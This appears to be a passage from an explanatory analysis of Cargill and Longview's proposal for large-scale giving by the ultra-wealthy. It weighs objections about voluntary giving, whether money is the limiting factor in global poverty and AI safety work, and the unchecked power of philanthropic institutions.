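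The most obvious objection is that rich people will not give this much voluntarily. The Institute for Policy Studies (2026), a left-leaning US think tank, has consistently found in years of reports on wealthy donors that giving does not keep pace with wealth as people get richer. According to Fortune (2025), nearly 148,000 ultra-wealthy Americans owned $17.1 trillion in 2023. If they gave 2.5% of that each year, they would give about $428 billion, close to the roughly $500 billion that Longview estimates all Americans give now. Longview's campaign page invites readers to pledge 10%, but has no count of how many have done so.

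In its study of the Giving Pledge, through which billionaires promise to give away most of their fortunes, the Institute for Policy Studies recommends taxing wealth and tightening the rules on private foundations. The pledge's organisers told Fortune (2025) that the institute's data were incomplete and left out gifts to foundations. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether money counts as given when it reaches a foundation or only when a working charity receives it.

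Cargill can fairly answer the charge of naivety by saying that her sum is a thought experiment, and the report states that it is not a definitive plan. The $3.5 trillion is therefore not a forecast of what persuasion could raise. Her argument about what the very rich can afford is stronger. A gift of 2.5% a year is less than the 3% real return assumed in the report, so a large fortune could keep growing if its owner spent little and paid little tax. Bridgespan (2026) found that the richest 0.1% of Americans had increased their share of the country's wealth from 10.6% to 14.4% since 2010. The argument is much weaker for someone whose wealth is mostly a family home.

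Another objection is that money may not be what limits progress. Moorhouse and colleagues largely concede this. Cash transfers on such a scale would need better payment systems and the cooperation of local governments, and the health estimates hold only if there are enough trained staff. AI safety had only a few hundred researchers at the time. Split among 500 researchers, $1.5 billion would be $3 million each, so much of the first year's money would probably have to be spent on training and computing power or held until good projects appeared.

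The limit is probably further off for global poverty. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calls $50 billion a year "far from unspendable" and notes that the US government disbursed about that much in foreign aid in 2025. But Cargill's poverty programme would cost five times as much in a single year, so the comparison supports a large expansion more clearly than it supports her full figure.

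The hardest objection for Cargill concerns the power of philanthropic institutions, which the Institute for Policy Studies describes as "under-scrutinized sites of concentrated power" that billionaires can use to launder their reputations. Cargill and her co-authors acknowledge much of this. They write that rich people often give in exchange for influence or a better reputation, and that companies use philanthropy for "greenwashing". They hope to encourage a better kind of giving, and add that philanthropy has to work alongside political processes.

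They do not propose any new check on donors, though, or say who would control the hundreds of billions of dollars to be spent over the following decades. Cash transfers avoid some of the problem, because the recipients decide how to use the money. But in *The Long View* Cargill admires philanthropists for acting before the public agreed with them. The same independence would protect donors with bad judgement, and she offers no way to identify such donors in advance. Longview also has an interest in the answer, since it advises the people whose gifts she wants to increase.
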